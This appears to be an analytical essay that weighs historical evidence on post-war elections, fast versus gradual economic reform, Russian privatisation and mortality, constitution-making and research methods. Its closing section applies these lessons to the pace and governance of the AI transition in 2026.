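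Soon after a war, the strongest political forces are usually the factions that fought it. One of them might agree to an election and then reject the result. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a rebel movement, losing is worth nothing, and returning to war is worth 30. With a 40 per cent chance of winning, the election is worth 40 on average, which is more than 30, so the movement takes part. If it loses, it can accept the result and get nothing, or return to war and get 30.

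The movement will accept defeat only if fighting becomes less attractive or losing becomes more bearable. Most of the conditions that Brancati and Snyder found to reduce the risk of renewed war do one or the other. A decisive victory, demobilisation and peacekeepers all make it harder to resume the war, while power-sharing promises the loser a place in government. The risk is also lower where there is a stronger bureaucracy, more law and order, and less corruption.

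Power-sharing, however, may lead to renewed fighting later, because it can keep the wartime leaders in office and preserve the divisions they fought over. An election without power-sharing can also lead to a later rebellion if the winners exclude and exploit the losing side.

Thomas Flores and Irfan Nooruddin put more weight on disarmament. According to the Mershon Center's *Voting for Peace*, which summarises their research, peace agreements often require armed groups to disarm, but the groups stall until after the election because, once disarmed, they can't force the winner to keep its promises. Flores and Nooruddin found that delaying the election until at least the third year after the war significantly reduces the risk of renewed fighting. They consider elections most dangerous in countries with no experience of democracy.

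Mozambique used a delay of this kind to prepare. Its peace agreement of October 1992 called for an election within a year, but the armies were slow to demobilise and the vote took place after two. More than 6,000 peacekeepers were in the country, whereas Angola had only a few hundred United Nations observers. The Renamo rebels lost the election and took their seats in parliament. Nearly two decades passed before they took up arms again, on a much smaller scale. Preparation was probably not the only reason for the difference, since Savimbi could pay for a war with diamonds and Renamo had no comparable income.

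Delaying elections has drawbacks too, because someone has to govern without a mandate in the meantime. Elections can also help to end a war. According to the Center for Global Development's *Post-Conflict Elections* (2012), the political scientist Aila Matanock argues that a peace agreement is more credible when it lets armed groups stand for election. Her argument is about who takes part, so it is compatible with waiting. Larry Diamond has suggested holding local elections first, to bring former fighters into government gradually, but Brancati and Snyder found no consistent difference between holding local elections first and holding national ones first.

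One master's thesis suggests that early elections do no harm in the longer run. *Do Early Elections Matter?* (Morrison, 2025) uses 52 observations from 1990 to 2021, weighted so that countries with and without early elections resemble each other on measured characteristics. Countries that held early elections tended to have less political violence in the medium term, and the difference shrank after ten years.

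This conflicts with the earlier findings less than it seems to. Morrison counts any election in the first four years as early, so he treats a vote in the third or fourth year as early, while Flores and Nooruddin treat it as late. He also measures violence from about the fifth year onwards, so he misses much of the fighting that an early vote might set off. Countries that held an election within four years may also have been more peaceful to begin with. Morrison accepts that early elections raise the risk of another war. His results give some reason to think an early election does no further harm if the peace survives it, but the peace in Angola did not survive the election.

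### The case for speed and the case for patience

The governments that replaced communism had to decide how quickly to free prices, open up trade and sell state firms. Poland freed most prices on 1 January 1990, as part of a programme that its supporters called a "big bang" and its critics called "shock therapy". China had begun its reforms more cautiously in 1979. It kept state prices for the output its factories owed under the plan and let them sell anything extra at market prices.

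Economists still disagree about whether rapid or gradual reform was better. Iwasaki and Suzuki (2014), in *Radicalism versus Gradualism*, surveyed 137 studies and saw no sign that the two sides were converging. They also found that advocates of speed mostly agree with one another, whereas gradualists hold several positions. Some want every reform to go slowly, and others care mainly about the order of reforms.

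Sieroń (2025), in *Fast and Furious vs. Slow and Gentle*, sets out the case for speed. People accept hardship more readily just after an old regime falls, so reformers have to act before that willingness fades. Partial reform also creates profits for insiders. If the state sells oil to favoured traders at 10 and they can resell it at 100, they make 90 without producing anything. This gives them the money and the motive to block further reform.

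Gradualists reply that markets need courts, regulators and tax offices, which take years to build. They also want to see how one step turns out before taking the next. In *What is Shock Therapy?*, Murrell (1993) objected to the philosophy behind the big bang, which he saw as a plan to change society irreversibly before anyone could organise against it. He doubted that a few experts knew enough to design new institutions from scratch, and placed his own view in the tradition of Edmund Burke.

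Both sides are partly arguing about reversibility. The possibility of turning back reassures gradualists, because it lets a government correct mistakes, but worries radicals, because it lets opponents undo good reforms. Suppose a reform has an even chance of gaining 10 a year or losing 10 a year over ten years:

- If nobody can undo the reform, starting at once has an expected value of zero.
- If waiting a year would show whether the reform is good, waiting is worth 45, an even chance of nine good years.
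- If that delay also gives opponents a 60 per cent chance of blocking the reform for ever, waiting is worth only 18.
- If the government can cancel a bad reform after a year, starting at once is worth 45, an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 10.

In this example, the government should start the reform at once if it can reverse it later. If it can't, it should wait, even at a considerable risk that opponents will block the reform. But waiting only helps if the government learns from it.

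### How the verdict depends on countries and years

Popov (2007), in *Shock Therapy versus Gradualism Reconsidered*, uses a simple model to explain why speed might be costly. A fifth of the economy can't compete at market prices and has to disappear. Its machines are useless elsewhere, so the competitive sector can grow only through new investment. The country invests 10 per cent of its output each year, and every three units of investment add one unit of annual output. Setting the starting level at 100, Popov's assumptions give these results:

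| How fast the uncompetitive sector shrinks | Output after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 83 | 95 | 112 |
| By 30% a year | 97 | 100 | 115 |
| By 10% a year | 101 | 109 | 124 |

The slower paths do better because the old factories help to pay for the new ones. Most of the difference fades once no path has any old factories left. In the very long run, sudden closure leaves output about 5 per cent below the slowest path, a modest but lasting loss. However, the model leaves out insiders who profit from delay, and they are the radicals' main worry.

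Popov's statistical analysis covers 28 countries, including China, Vietnam and Mongolia. For the slump of 1989 to 1996, three factors account for 83 per cent of the variation in how much output changed: the distortions left by central planning, inflation, and the strength of the rule of law relative to democracy. A country's degree of liberalisation made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for these factors. This is weak evidence that speed did no harm, because 28 countries are too few to separate many causes and, as Popov notes, only China had freed its prices gradually.

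During the recovery from 1995 to 2005, further liberalisation was mostly associated with faster growth. The evidence in favour of the reforms was therefore weaker in 1996 than it was ten years later.

Oleh Havrylyshyn and his co-authors strongly favoured rapid reform in a 2016 Cato Institute review of 25 years of reform. They classed countries mainly by how far each had moved towards a market economy in the first three or four years. The rapid reformers, in central Europe and the Baltic states, had shorter recessions and ended up with higher incomes. The share of people living on less than two dollars a day stayed very low in these countries but peaked at over 40 per cent in the slower former Soviet republics. The rapid reformers also built better institutions, though more slowly than they freed their markets.

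China is the main reason the two studies disagree. Popov includes it, and it grew faster than any other country in his data without a recession. Havrylyshyn's review leaves China, Vietnam and Mongolia out of its comparisons. Adding China makes gradualism look much better, but China differed from eastern Europe in more than the pace of reform. It had less distorted industry to dismantle, and its state never collapsed.

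Vietnam helps to separate these explanations. It freed most prices at once in 1989, much as Poland did a year later, yet its output kept growing by 5 or 6 per cent a year. China and Vietnam moved at different speeds and both avoided a slump, which suggests that their starting conditions and functioning states mattered more than the pace. *Lessons from the Transition Economies* (Popov, 2009) concludes that the best policy depends on a country's history and level of development.

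Comparisons within the former Soviet Union also depend on the period measured. Between 1990 and 1995, output fell by 18 per cent in Uzbekistan, a slow reformer, and by 36 to 60 per cent in the Baltic states. Over 25 years, the Baltic states did much better than most of the former Soviet Union. But Belarus, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan, which reformed least, did slightly better economically than the gradual reformers. The Cato Institute review calls this an unresolved puzzle, though Turkmenistan's gas and Russian subsidies to Belarus explain part of it.

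Russia is hard to classify. Its reforms of 1992 began almost as boldly as Poland's, but their architect, Yegor Gaidar, soon lost office and his successors reversed some of them. Havrylyshyn and his co-authors call this an "aborted big bang" and count Russia among the gradual reformers when they compare results. That classification is defensible as a description of what happened, but it makes speed look safer than it is, because a government that chooses a big bang can't know whether it will stay in power long enough to finish.

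The classification also affects their evidence about oligarchs. The gradual reformers had 0.485 billionaires per million people, against 0.255 in central and eastern Europe and 0.11 in the Baltic states. But the gradual group includes Russia, where some of the largest fortunes came from fast privatisation.

The post-communist record is also a weak test of gradualism. Havrylyshyn and his co-authors point out that no post-communist country built its market institutions before freeing its markets. Many leaders who said they needed more time were protecting their own privileges. The slow reformers of the former Soviet Union are therefore better evidence of what happens when insiders delay reform than of how the careful sequence recommended by gradualists would work.

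Poland is the strongest example for the radicals. Sieroń reports that income per head was 63 per cent higher in 2004 than in 1990, and that it rose from 31 per cent of Germany's level in 1990 to 70 per cent in 2023. Official figures show output falling by 18 per cent in 1990 and 1991, but one estimate that corrects for misleading communist-era statistics puts the fall at about 7 per cent. Some of the fall was not due to the reforms. Finland, which already had a market economy, suffered a similar slump when its trade with the Soviet Union collapsed.

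Even so, Poland moved quickly only in some respects. It freed most prices and opened up trade almost at once, but it raised energy prices in steps and took until late 1998 to bring inflation below 10 per cent. It expanded unemployment benefits and pensions to protect people from the worst effects, and privatised large state firms slowly. Poland therefore moved fast mainly on measures a government could still adjust, and more slowly on privatisation, which is very hard to undo. Russia, by contrast, privatised thousands of large and medium-sized firms between 1992 and 1994.

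### Privatisation and the deaths of Russian men

The collapse of the Soviet Union coincided with a large rise in deaths. *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region* reports that premature deaths among Russian men rose from 1,113 per 100,000 in 1990 to 1,875 in 1994, an increase of two-thirds. If rushed reform contributed to these deaths, it did harm that no later economic recovery could undo.

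Stuckler, King and McKee (2009), in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, argued that a rushed transition did lasting damage. They compared death rates among working-age men in post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. They counted a country as a mass privatiser if it transferred at least a quarter of its large state firms within two years, through vouchers and giveaways to insiders. Mass privatisation was associated with a 12.8 per cent rise in these death rates. They suggested unemployment as one cause, and found no significant effect where more than 45 per cent of people belonged to a social organisation, such as a church or union.

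Two groups of economists reanalysed the data and rejected this conclusion. Earle and Gehlbach (2010), in *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis*, found that the link did not survive reasonable changes to the method. Their letter to the *Lancet*, *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (2010), describes three such changes for the former Soviet countries:

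1. They recoded mass privatisation to match the published definition, because the original data did not always follow it.
2. They allowed a year or two for privatisation to affect deaths.
3. They allowed each country to have its own long-term trend in mortality.

Any one of these substantially weakened the link, and any two removed it. Earle and Gehlbach also found no effect across Russia's regions in the early 1990s and little support for the unemployment explanation. Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski (2010), in *Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?*, likewise found problems with the data and concluded that the claim did not stand up.

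Stuckler, King and McKee (2010), in *Did mass privatisation really increase post-communist mortality?*, accused both groups of "data torture" and of making biologically implausible assumptions. They have a point about the delay, since a man who loses his job can drink himself to death within months. Separate trends for each country can also absorb part of a real effect when the data cover only fourteen years. But neither point addresses the complaint about coding, and the result is weak evidence because it disappears so easily.

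*The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) avoided many of these problems by comparing 20 towns within Russia that each depended on one large employer. In ten towns, the firm had transferred at least 90 per cent of its shares within two years, while in the other ten it had never transferred as much as half in any two years. The researchers matched the towns on eight characteristics, including population, pollution and earlier death rates, and then interviewed almost 14,000 residents about their parents, siblings and partners.

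Between 1992 and 1998, 10.6 per cent of men in the fast group died, compared with 9.3 per cent in the slow group. After adjustments, the death rate was 13 to 21 per cent higher in the fast towns, depending on the method. The lowest estimate controls for drinking and smoking. Controlling for these may hide part of the effect if privatisation led men to drink more. The gap persisted between 1999 and 2006. Among women, it was similar in size but usually not statistically significant.

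Two checks make the result more convincing. From 1985 to 1991, before privatisation began, death rates did not differ between the fast and slow towns. Death rates also did not differ among relatives who had lived elsewhere for much of the 1990s, so the families in the fast towns were not simply less healthy.

Vlassov and Vishnevsky (2017), in *Privatisation and mortality in Russia*, object that healthy people may have left the towns that privatised quickly. They also note that the government banned the early privatisation of some enterprises, whose towns may have kept privileged supplies that protected people's health. This second objection is serious, because those privileges would have made a difference only once supplies elsewhere collapsed, so the check on earlier death rates would not detect them. Vlassov and Vishnevsky add that many of the people who died in the 1990s would otherwise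 have died in the late 1980s, but that should have affected both groups of towns.

The town study therefore makes it plausible that fast privatisation killed some men, at least in towns where one firm provided the jobs and often the housing and health care too. An effect confined to such towns could easily disappear in regional averages, and would be far too small to explain the national rise in deaths. Alcohol was probably a larger cause. *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017* describes how the state abandoned its campaign against drinking in the late 1980s and then lifted its controls on alcohol almost overnight, which flooded the cities with cheap drink. Lifting the controls was also a hasty reform, so haste may have killed people even if the critics are right about privatisation.

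### How long should it take to write a constitution?

In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied constitutions since 1789 and estimated that half are gone within 19 years. Constitutions tended to last longer if more groups had taken part in making them, and if they were more detailed and easier to amend.

These findings bear only indirectly on speed. Consulting many groups and settling details takes time, so a very short deadline may produce a less durable constitution. But extra months do not help if the same few people spend them working in private. In a review published the same year, Ginsburg, Elkins and Justin Blount noted much speculation but little evidence about how the process of making a constitution affects the result.

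Japan's constitution was drafted in a week and is still in force, as is the French constitution of 1958, which took a few months. Chile's elected convention worked for a year on a draft that voters rejected in 2022. These examples can't settle whether rushing does lasting damage, because people remember the quick constitutions that lasted and forget the many that didn't.

*When Talk Trumps Text* (Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi, 2015) examined 138 constitutions adopted between 1974 and 2011. Countries tended to become more democratic when citizens had helped make the constitution, and participation in the drafting mattered much more than a referendum at the end. If that is right, a government can't make up for a rushed and secretive draft by asking voters to approve it. But governments that involve the public may already be more committed to democracy, which could explain part of the finding.

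Gabriel Negretto (2020), in *Constitution-making and liberal democracy*, attributes the benefit to cooperation among several elected parties and doubts that it comes from direct participation. He argues that this cooperation gives the opposition the means to restrain the government later. He expects the effect mainly in a constitution's early years, while the balance of power among those parties has changed little.

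A country may need working rules before it has time to consult voters. South Africa dealt with this by writing its constitution in two stages. The negotiators agreed on an interim constitution in 1993, along with 34 principles that the final one had to respect. Voters then elected an assembly, which had two years to write the permanent text. The Constitutional Court sent the first version back in 1996 because parts of it did not meet the principles, and approved a revised version later that year. This let South Africa hold its first democratic election quickly without making the hurried rules permanent.

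An interim arrangement offers this protection only if someone can replace it. South Africa had a deadline, an elected assembly to write the replacement and a court to check it. Czechoslovakia kept its Communist constitution as a stopgap, and the vetoes in it prevented Czechs and Slovaks from replacing it. West German politicians called their Basic Law provisional in 1949 because they expected the country to reunite. When it did in 1990, Germany kept the Basic Law, which had served West Germans well for four decades.

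## How much of the pattern is cause, and how much is selection?

South Africa ended apartheid through negotiation, and its democracy has lasted. But in 1990 it also had strong unions, an organised opposition and a working state. These made negotiation easier, and they might have protected democracy however it arrived. Researchers call it a selection effect when a mode of transition looks better than it is because places already likely to do well tend to choose it.

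Cervellati and colleagues found that violence was more likely in unequal countries, which might have had worse democracies even without the violence. Even the division of Germany, which looks almost like an experiment in imposing communism, separated regions that already differed. Before 1945, the future East Germany had lower church attendance, more women in paid work and more Communist voters than the west.

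### A gap with no effect behind it

Suppose 100 countries leave dictatorship, and half have favourable conditions, such as high incomes and a capable state. Of those 50, 80 per cent negotiate their transition, compared with 20 per cent of the other 50. Democracy survives in 80 per cent of the countries with favourable conditions and 40 per cent of the rest, whether they negotiated or fought.

| Conditions | Negotiated | Of these, survived | Violent | Of these, survived |
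|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 40 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| Unfavourable | 10 | 4 | 40 | 16 |
| All | 50 | 36 (72%) | 50 | 24 (48%) |

In this example, negotiated transitions do much better overall, although the mode of transition makes no difference to any country. The gap arises because favourable conditions are 60 percentage points more common among the countries that negotiated, and those conditions raise survival by 40 points. Multiplying the two gives a false gap of 0.6 × 40 = 24 points. A hidden advantage can therefore produce a large false gap only if it is much more common in one group and also has a large effect on the outcome.

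### What better comparisons can repair

Bayer and colleagues used matching to study protest campaigns, and Downes and Monten used it to study foreign interventions. In the example, matching would remove the gap because it would compare 80 per cent with 80 per cent and 40 with 40. But this depends on measuring conditions accurately. If researchers put one country in five in the wrong category, the matched comparison would still show a gap of about 18 points, and matching would remove only about a quarter of the error.

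Cervellati and colleagues studied civil liberties, and Olar and Neundorf studied support for democracy, using difference-in-differences designs, which remove any constant advantage one group has over the other. The results are wrong if the groups would have diverged anyway. Slow divergence is unlikely to explain Bethke and Pinckney's result, because their two groups were level just before the transition and well apart soon after it. Something else that changed at the same time could still explain it, such as foreign aid that went mainly to countries with popular movements.

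An instrumental variable pushes countries towards one mode of transition for reasons unrelated to their prospects. The French occupation study used the length of French rule as an instrument to isolate reforms that came from outside. Suppose that half of our 100 countries happen to have a skilled mediator nearby, which raises the share that negotiate from 40 to 60 per cent. If 60 per cent of democracies survive in both halves, an analyst can correctly conclude that negotiation has no effect.

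But if the mediators also bring aid that raises survival by four points, the analyst will attribute those four points to the extra 20 per cent of countries that negotiated. The estimated effect of negotiation will then be 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20 points, even though none of it comes from negotiation. Instruments are therefore risky for studying transitions, because it is hard to think of anything that pushes a country towards war without affecting its later politics in some other way.

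### Problems in the data

These methods also can't correct for a bad classification. Researchers usually classify transitions years later, when they know how things turned out. Suppose 50 negotiated and 50 violent transitions each produce 30 lasting democracies. Looking back at five of the negotiated transitions that failed, researchers notice there were riots and move them to the violent group. The survival rates become 67 per cent for negotiated transitions and 55 per cent for violent ones.

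Even deciding whether a transition took place takes a lot of judgement. Lueders and Lust (2017), in *Multiple Measurements, Elusive Agreement, and Unstable Outcomes*, compared ten common indicators of transitions to democracy. At least one indicator recorded a transition in 457 cases, but all the available indicators agreed in only 14 of them. Some of the disagreement is about the exact year, but allowing a margin of one year either side did not change their conclusions.

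Lueders and Lust explain that coders usually record regime changes after the fact and rely on conspicuous events when information is scarce. Between 1950 and 2010, indicators of regime change agreed about twice as often on transitions in election years as on those in other years. Gradual negotiated change is therefore easy to misdate or miss. Lueders and Lust also reran the analyses from nine published articles on the causes of regime change, and most of the models reproduced the original result with fewer than half of the alternative indicators.

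Many studies include only transitions that reached democracy, which can hide the harm violence does. Suppose 100 peaceful and 100 violent movements challenge dictators, and half of each group have favourable conditions. The table shows how many reach democracy, again assuming that whether a democracy survives depends only on conditions.

| Movements | Reach democracy, favourable conditions | Reach democracy, unfavourable conditions | Democracies that survive |
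|---|---|---|---|
| 100 peaceful | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 44 of 70 (63%) |
| 100 violent | 20 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 18 of 25 (72%) |

A study of only the 95 democracies would find that those born in violence last longer, even though a violent movement has an 18 per cent chance of producing a lasting democracy, against 44 per cent for a peaceful one. The few violent movements that reach democracy mostly have favourable conditions, which also help their democracies survive. Real armed campaigns also seldom lead to democracy, so studies of democratic survival could well understate the harm of violence in the same way.

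Controlling for income after the transition also causes problems. As Ray argued about such controls, it can hide part of the effect. It also leads to misleading comparisons, because a country that fought a civil war and is still as rich ten years later as its peaceful neighbour probably had some other advantage.

Leaving income out is also risky, because later income partly reflects how rich the country was to begin with. Broadstreet's *The Persistence of Historical Persistence* calls this a "tragic tradeoff". Researchers can avoid it by using income from before the transition, but income records may not exist for distant periods.

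### Effects that are said to last for centuries

Some economists argue that events from centuries ago still shape incomes and attitudes in the places where they happened. In 2019 the economist Morgan Kelly argued in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* that many of the findings behind this claim could be due to chance. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so data on 250 towns contain much less information than 250 independent observations.

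Conley and Kelly (2024) demonstrated this in an expanded version of the paper, published in a journal the following year. They scattered 250 imaginary towns across a map and gave each one a "historical" and a "modern" value. The two values were unrelated, but each tended to be similar in neighbouring towns. Researchers usually call a result significant if its t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, is above about 2 or below about -2. That should happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time, but here it happened in 38 per cent of simulations. Because neighbouring towns were so similar, an average across all 250 was about as uncertain as an average across 12 independent towns.

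They then retested one leading result from each of 30 published studies. They added variables for broad geographical patterns and calculated the uncertainty by dividing each map into a few large regions. Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the 5 per cent level. The 28 that lost significance included several about institutions that colonisers imposed, such as direct British rule in parts of India and forced mining labour in Spanish Peru.

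This doesn't show that the effects are absent. With four regions, the usual number, a t-statistic has to reach 3.2 to count as significant, so the method will miss many real effects. Conley and Kelly acknowledge that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". But Kelly's *Understanding Persistence*, which examined 25 studies, found that simple adjustments for geographical trends typically cut the estimated effects by more than half.

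Hans-Joachim Voth, who co-wrote two of the 30 studies, defended the field in *Persistence – Myth and Mystery*. He accepts that researchers often credit the wrong cause or search their data for a significant result, but concludes that persistence is real. Some of the better evidence comes from people who moved. Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon found that Africans from areas that suffered heavily from the slave trade were less trusting even after they settled elsewhere. Similarity between neighbouring places explains this less easily, because the migrants now live among people with a different history. *Persistence: A critical review* (2023), which replicated seven papers, also found moderate evidence of long-term effects that pass from parents to children.

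By 2026, the two sides had moved closer on the statistics. Müller and Watson (2024), in *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression*, showed that the usual corrections still produce false positives when places resemble each other very strongly, and developed tests to detect this. Becker, Boll and Voth (2026), one of whom is a prominent defender of persistence research, turned those tests into software in *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*, which helps others check for the problem.

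Researchers have not agreed on how to correct for spatial correlation. The most common method requires them to choose a distance beyond which places are treated as unrelated. *Bandwidth Selection for Spatial HAC Standard Errors* (2026) finds that this method understates uncertainty if the distance is too short or too long. *Recent developments in spatial econometrics* (2026), a survey of the field, cites Conley and Kelly's work as a warning that ignoring spatial correlation can produce spurious findings. We don't yet know how many of the well-known historical results are true.

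The same difficulty affects studies that cover only a few decades. The countries that reformed or democratized fastest after communism were mostly close to western Europe, while several of the lasting dictatorships were in Central Asia. Effects attributed to the pace of reform and the strength of the opposition could therefore partly be effects of distance from the European Union. The French likewise ruled mainly the parts of Germany nearest to France. Conley and Kelly warn that even with a sound causal design, estimates from geographical data can look more precise than they are.

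### Which findings hold up best?

The findings on violence withstand these problems best, followed by those on imposition, then speed, and finally bargaining.

Selection alone is unlikely to explain why revolutionary dictatorships last so long. Their thirty-year survival rate was 52 percentage points higher than that of other autocracies. By the earlier arithmetic, a hidden advantage present in 80 per cent of revolutionary regimes and 20 per cent of the others would have to raise survival by 87 points to explain the whole gap. The main reasons for doubt are that there are few cases and that it is hard to separate the effects of violence from those of radical aims.

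The evidence linking severe violence to weaker civil liberties is also fairly strong, because the peaceful and violent cases started from similar scores. The evidence that nonviolent movements produce better democracies is weaker, because many of them succeeded in decades when international conditions favoured democracy.

The safest conclusion about imposition is that overthrowing a foreign government seldom produces a democracy. Matching similar countries reduces the bias that arises because interveners choose weak states, but probably doesn't remove it, so the true effect may be somewhat better than Downes and Monten estimated. Peceny nevertheless agrees that their matched results deserve more weight than the stronger results from the full data, which include thousands of observations that may not be comparable. The claim that imposed reforms made parts of Germany richer is much weaker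 because it relies on 13 territories close to one another.

The evidence on speed varies in quality. The study of Russian company towns is among the best designed because it checks earlier death rates, but its result may not apply elsewhere. Matching also supports the finding that early elections after a civil war are dangerous, although countries that were able to wait may have been safer in ways nobody measured. Comparisons of fast and slow market reform are the least reliable because the results depend so heavily on which countries researchers include and how they classify them.

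Bargaining comes last because researchers disagree about which transitions were bargains, and because the conditions that make a deal possible also help democracy survive. The dataset of 45 negotiations at least includes talks that failed, but researchers can't use it to separate the effect of a deal from the effect of those conditions.

The evidence about the terms of particular deals is better, because historians can trace a clause, such as the one on Chile's appointed senators, from the negotiations to its consequences without comparing countries.

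## How is the AI transition being made, and how like these cases is it?

By December 2026 the move towards transformative AI had been peaceful and very fast. A few companies, most of them American, were making the important decisions, and the public had little part in them. Among kinds of political change, this most resembles reform from above, like Bulgaria's in 1989, except that the people in charge run businesses and do not need to replace a government.

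The best-supported historical findings concern violence, which the AI transition has so far avoided. The AI transition most closely resembles past transitions in its speed and its bargains between elites, but the effects of these are much less certain.

### How fast is it going?

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, and its developers measure its errors as a "loss". *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a report for the evaluation group METR, uses OpenAI's own records to examine 13 models trained by the company since 2022, all tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

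In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation than AI speeding up its own development. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so when it solved the problem, the gains from two years of ordinary research came all at once.

A rough calculation makes this plausible. Over the four years or so before the break, the loss fell by about 0.09. If there was no progress in two of those years, the normal rate was about 0.045 a year. Two years of delayed progress plus nine months at the normal rate would come to about 0.12, which matches the drop over nine months on the steeper line. If gw is right, the line should flatten once OpenAI has worked through the backlog.

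Broader indexes of ability, which combine many tests, do not show the same break. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI progress to speed up further. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. At about that point, a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

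The forecast's main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, and would not have been surprised if the overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecast therefore relies heavily on an uncertain figure for one company.

Another pseudonymous commenter, nostalgebraist, disputes the usual reading of that figure in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread started in 2024. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic may have benefited later from large-scale training in step-by-step reasoning. In that case, its acceleration was a one-time increase and does not show that AI has begun to speed up AI research.

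The forecasters' earlier predictions also overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was moving at about 65 per cent of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. By November, however, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

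Society may change much more slowly than AI models do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will set the pace of social change. AI might discover drugs faster, for example, while clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended work. When AI agents wrote research papers, expert reviewers rejected them. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay from April 2025 that compares AI to electricity and the internet.

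Both forecasts could be right, in which case models would improve within months while courts, regulators and professions took years to adapt. The historical cases include similar problems. Angola held its election before its armies had disbanded, and Russia sold thousands of firms before it had built the institutions to regulate their owners. China and Vietnam reformed at different speeds, but both had working states and avoided a slump. Their experience gives some support to Kapoor and colleagues, who want to reform institutions as well as manage the technology.

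Slowing down is useful only if someone learns from the delay. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, relies on this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn a lot from current models, so he now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Such a delay would also give the public more time to deliberate.

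### Who makes the rules?

OpenAI writes its own rules for how its models should behave and publishes them as the Model Spec. In October 2026 it reorganised them around five values, including honesty and human agency. It explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models increasingly need to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

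This is like a constitution granted by a monarch, which may protect people but gives them no vote on amendments. The company that wrote it can change it easily, whereas Pinochet's constitution was hard to change. Users can also move to a competitor, but that helps only if the competitor offers something different.

The American government has mostly left AI companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump compared the one-page text to a constitution and called it "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start".

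The accord is an agreement between elites, but the pacts in Spain and Chile worked because they were between opponents who could hurt each other. The companies and the president all wanted AI development to continue, and nobody signed on behalf of the workers or communities that might lose from it. No trade union signed the accord, although political negotiations succeeded more often when unions took part.

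Competition also limits what each company can decide. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warns that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Suppose two companies would each gain 60 if both slowed down and 40 if both raced. If only one raced, it would gain 80 and the other 10. Whatever the other does, each company gains more by racing, so both race and end up with 40 instead of 60.

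Armed groups face the same problem when a peace agreement requires them to disarm, because whoever disarms first is left vulnerable. Promises help only if each side can check that the other is keeping them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies adopt "common limits" on their models and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's loss data, but warned that pretraining loss does not measure what models learn in later training.

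Outside assessors could do some of the checking. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have access much like that of its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, which can publish independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

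Amodei compares such assessors to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison overstates the assessors' authority, because bank supervisors have legal powers and these assessors depend on agreements with the companies they assess. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposes writing embedded evaluators into law. White (2026), in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, found that policymakers were still struggling to agree on how to balance safety and innovation.

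### Bargaining between rival states

The United States and China are negotiating over AI while competing to lead it. After a summit in September 2026, the U.S. government announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Amodei welcomed the channel but wants the United States to keep its controls on exports to China.

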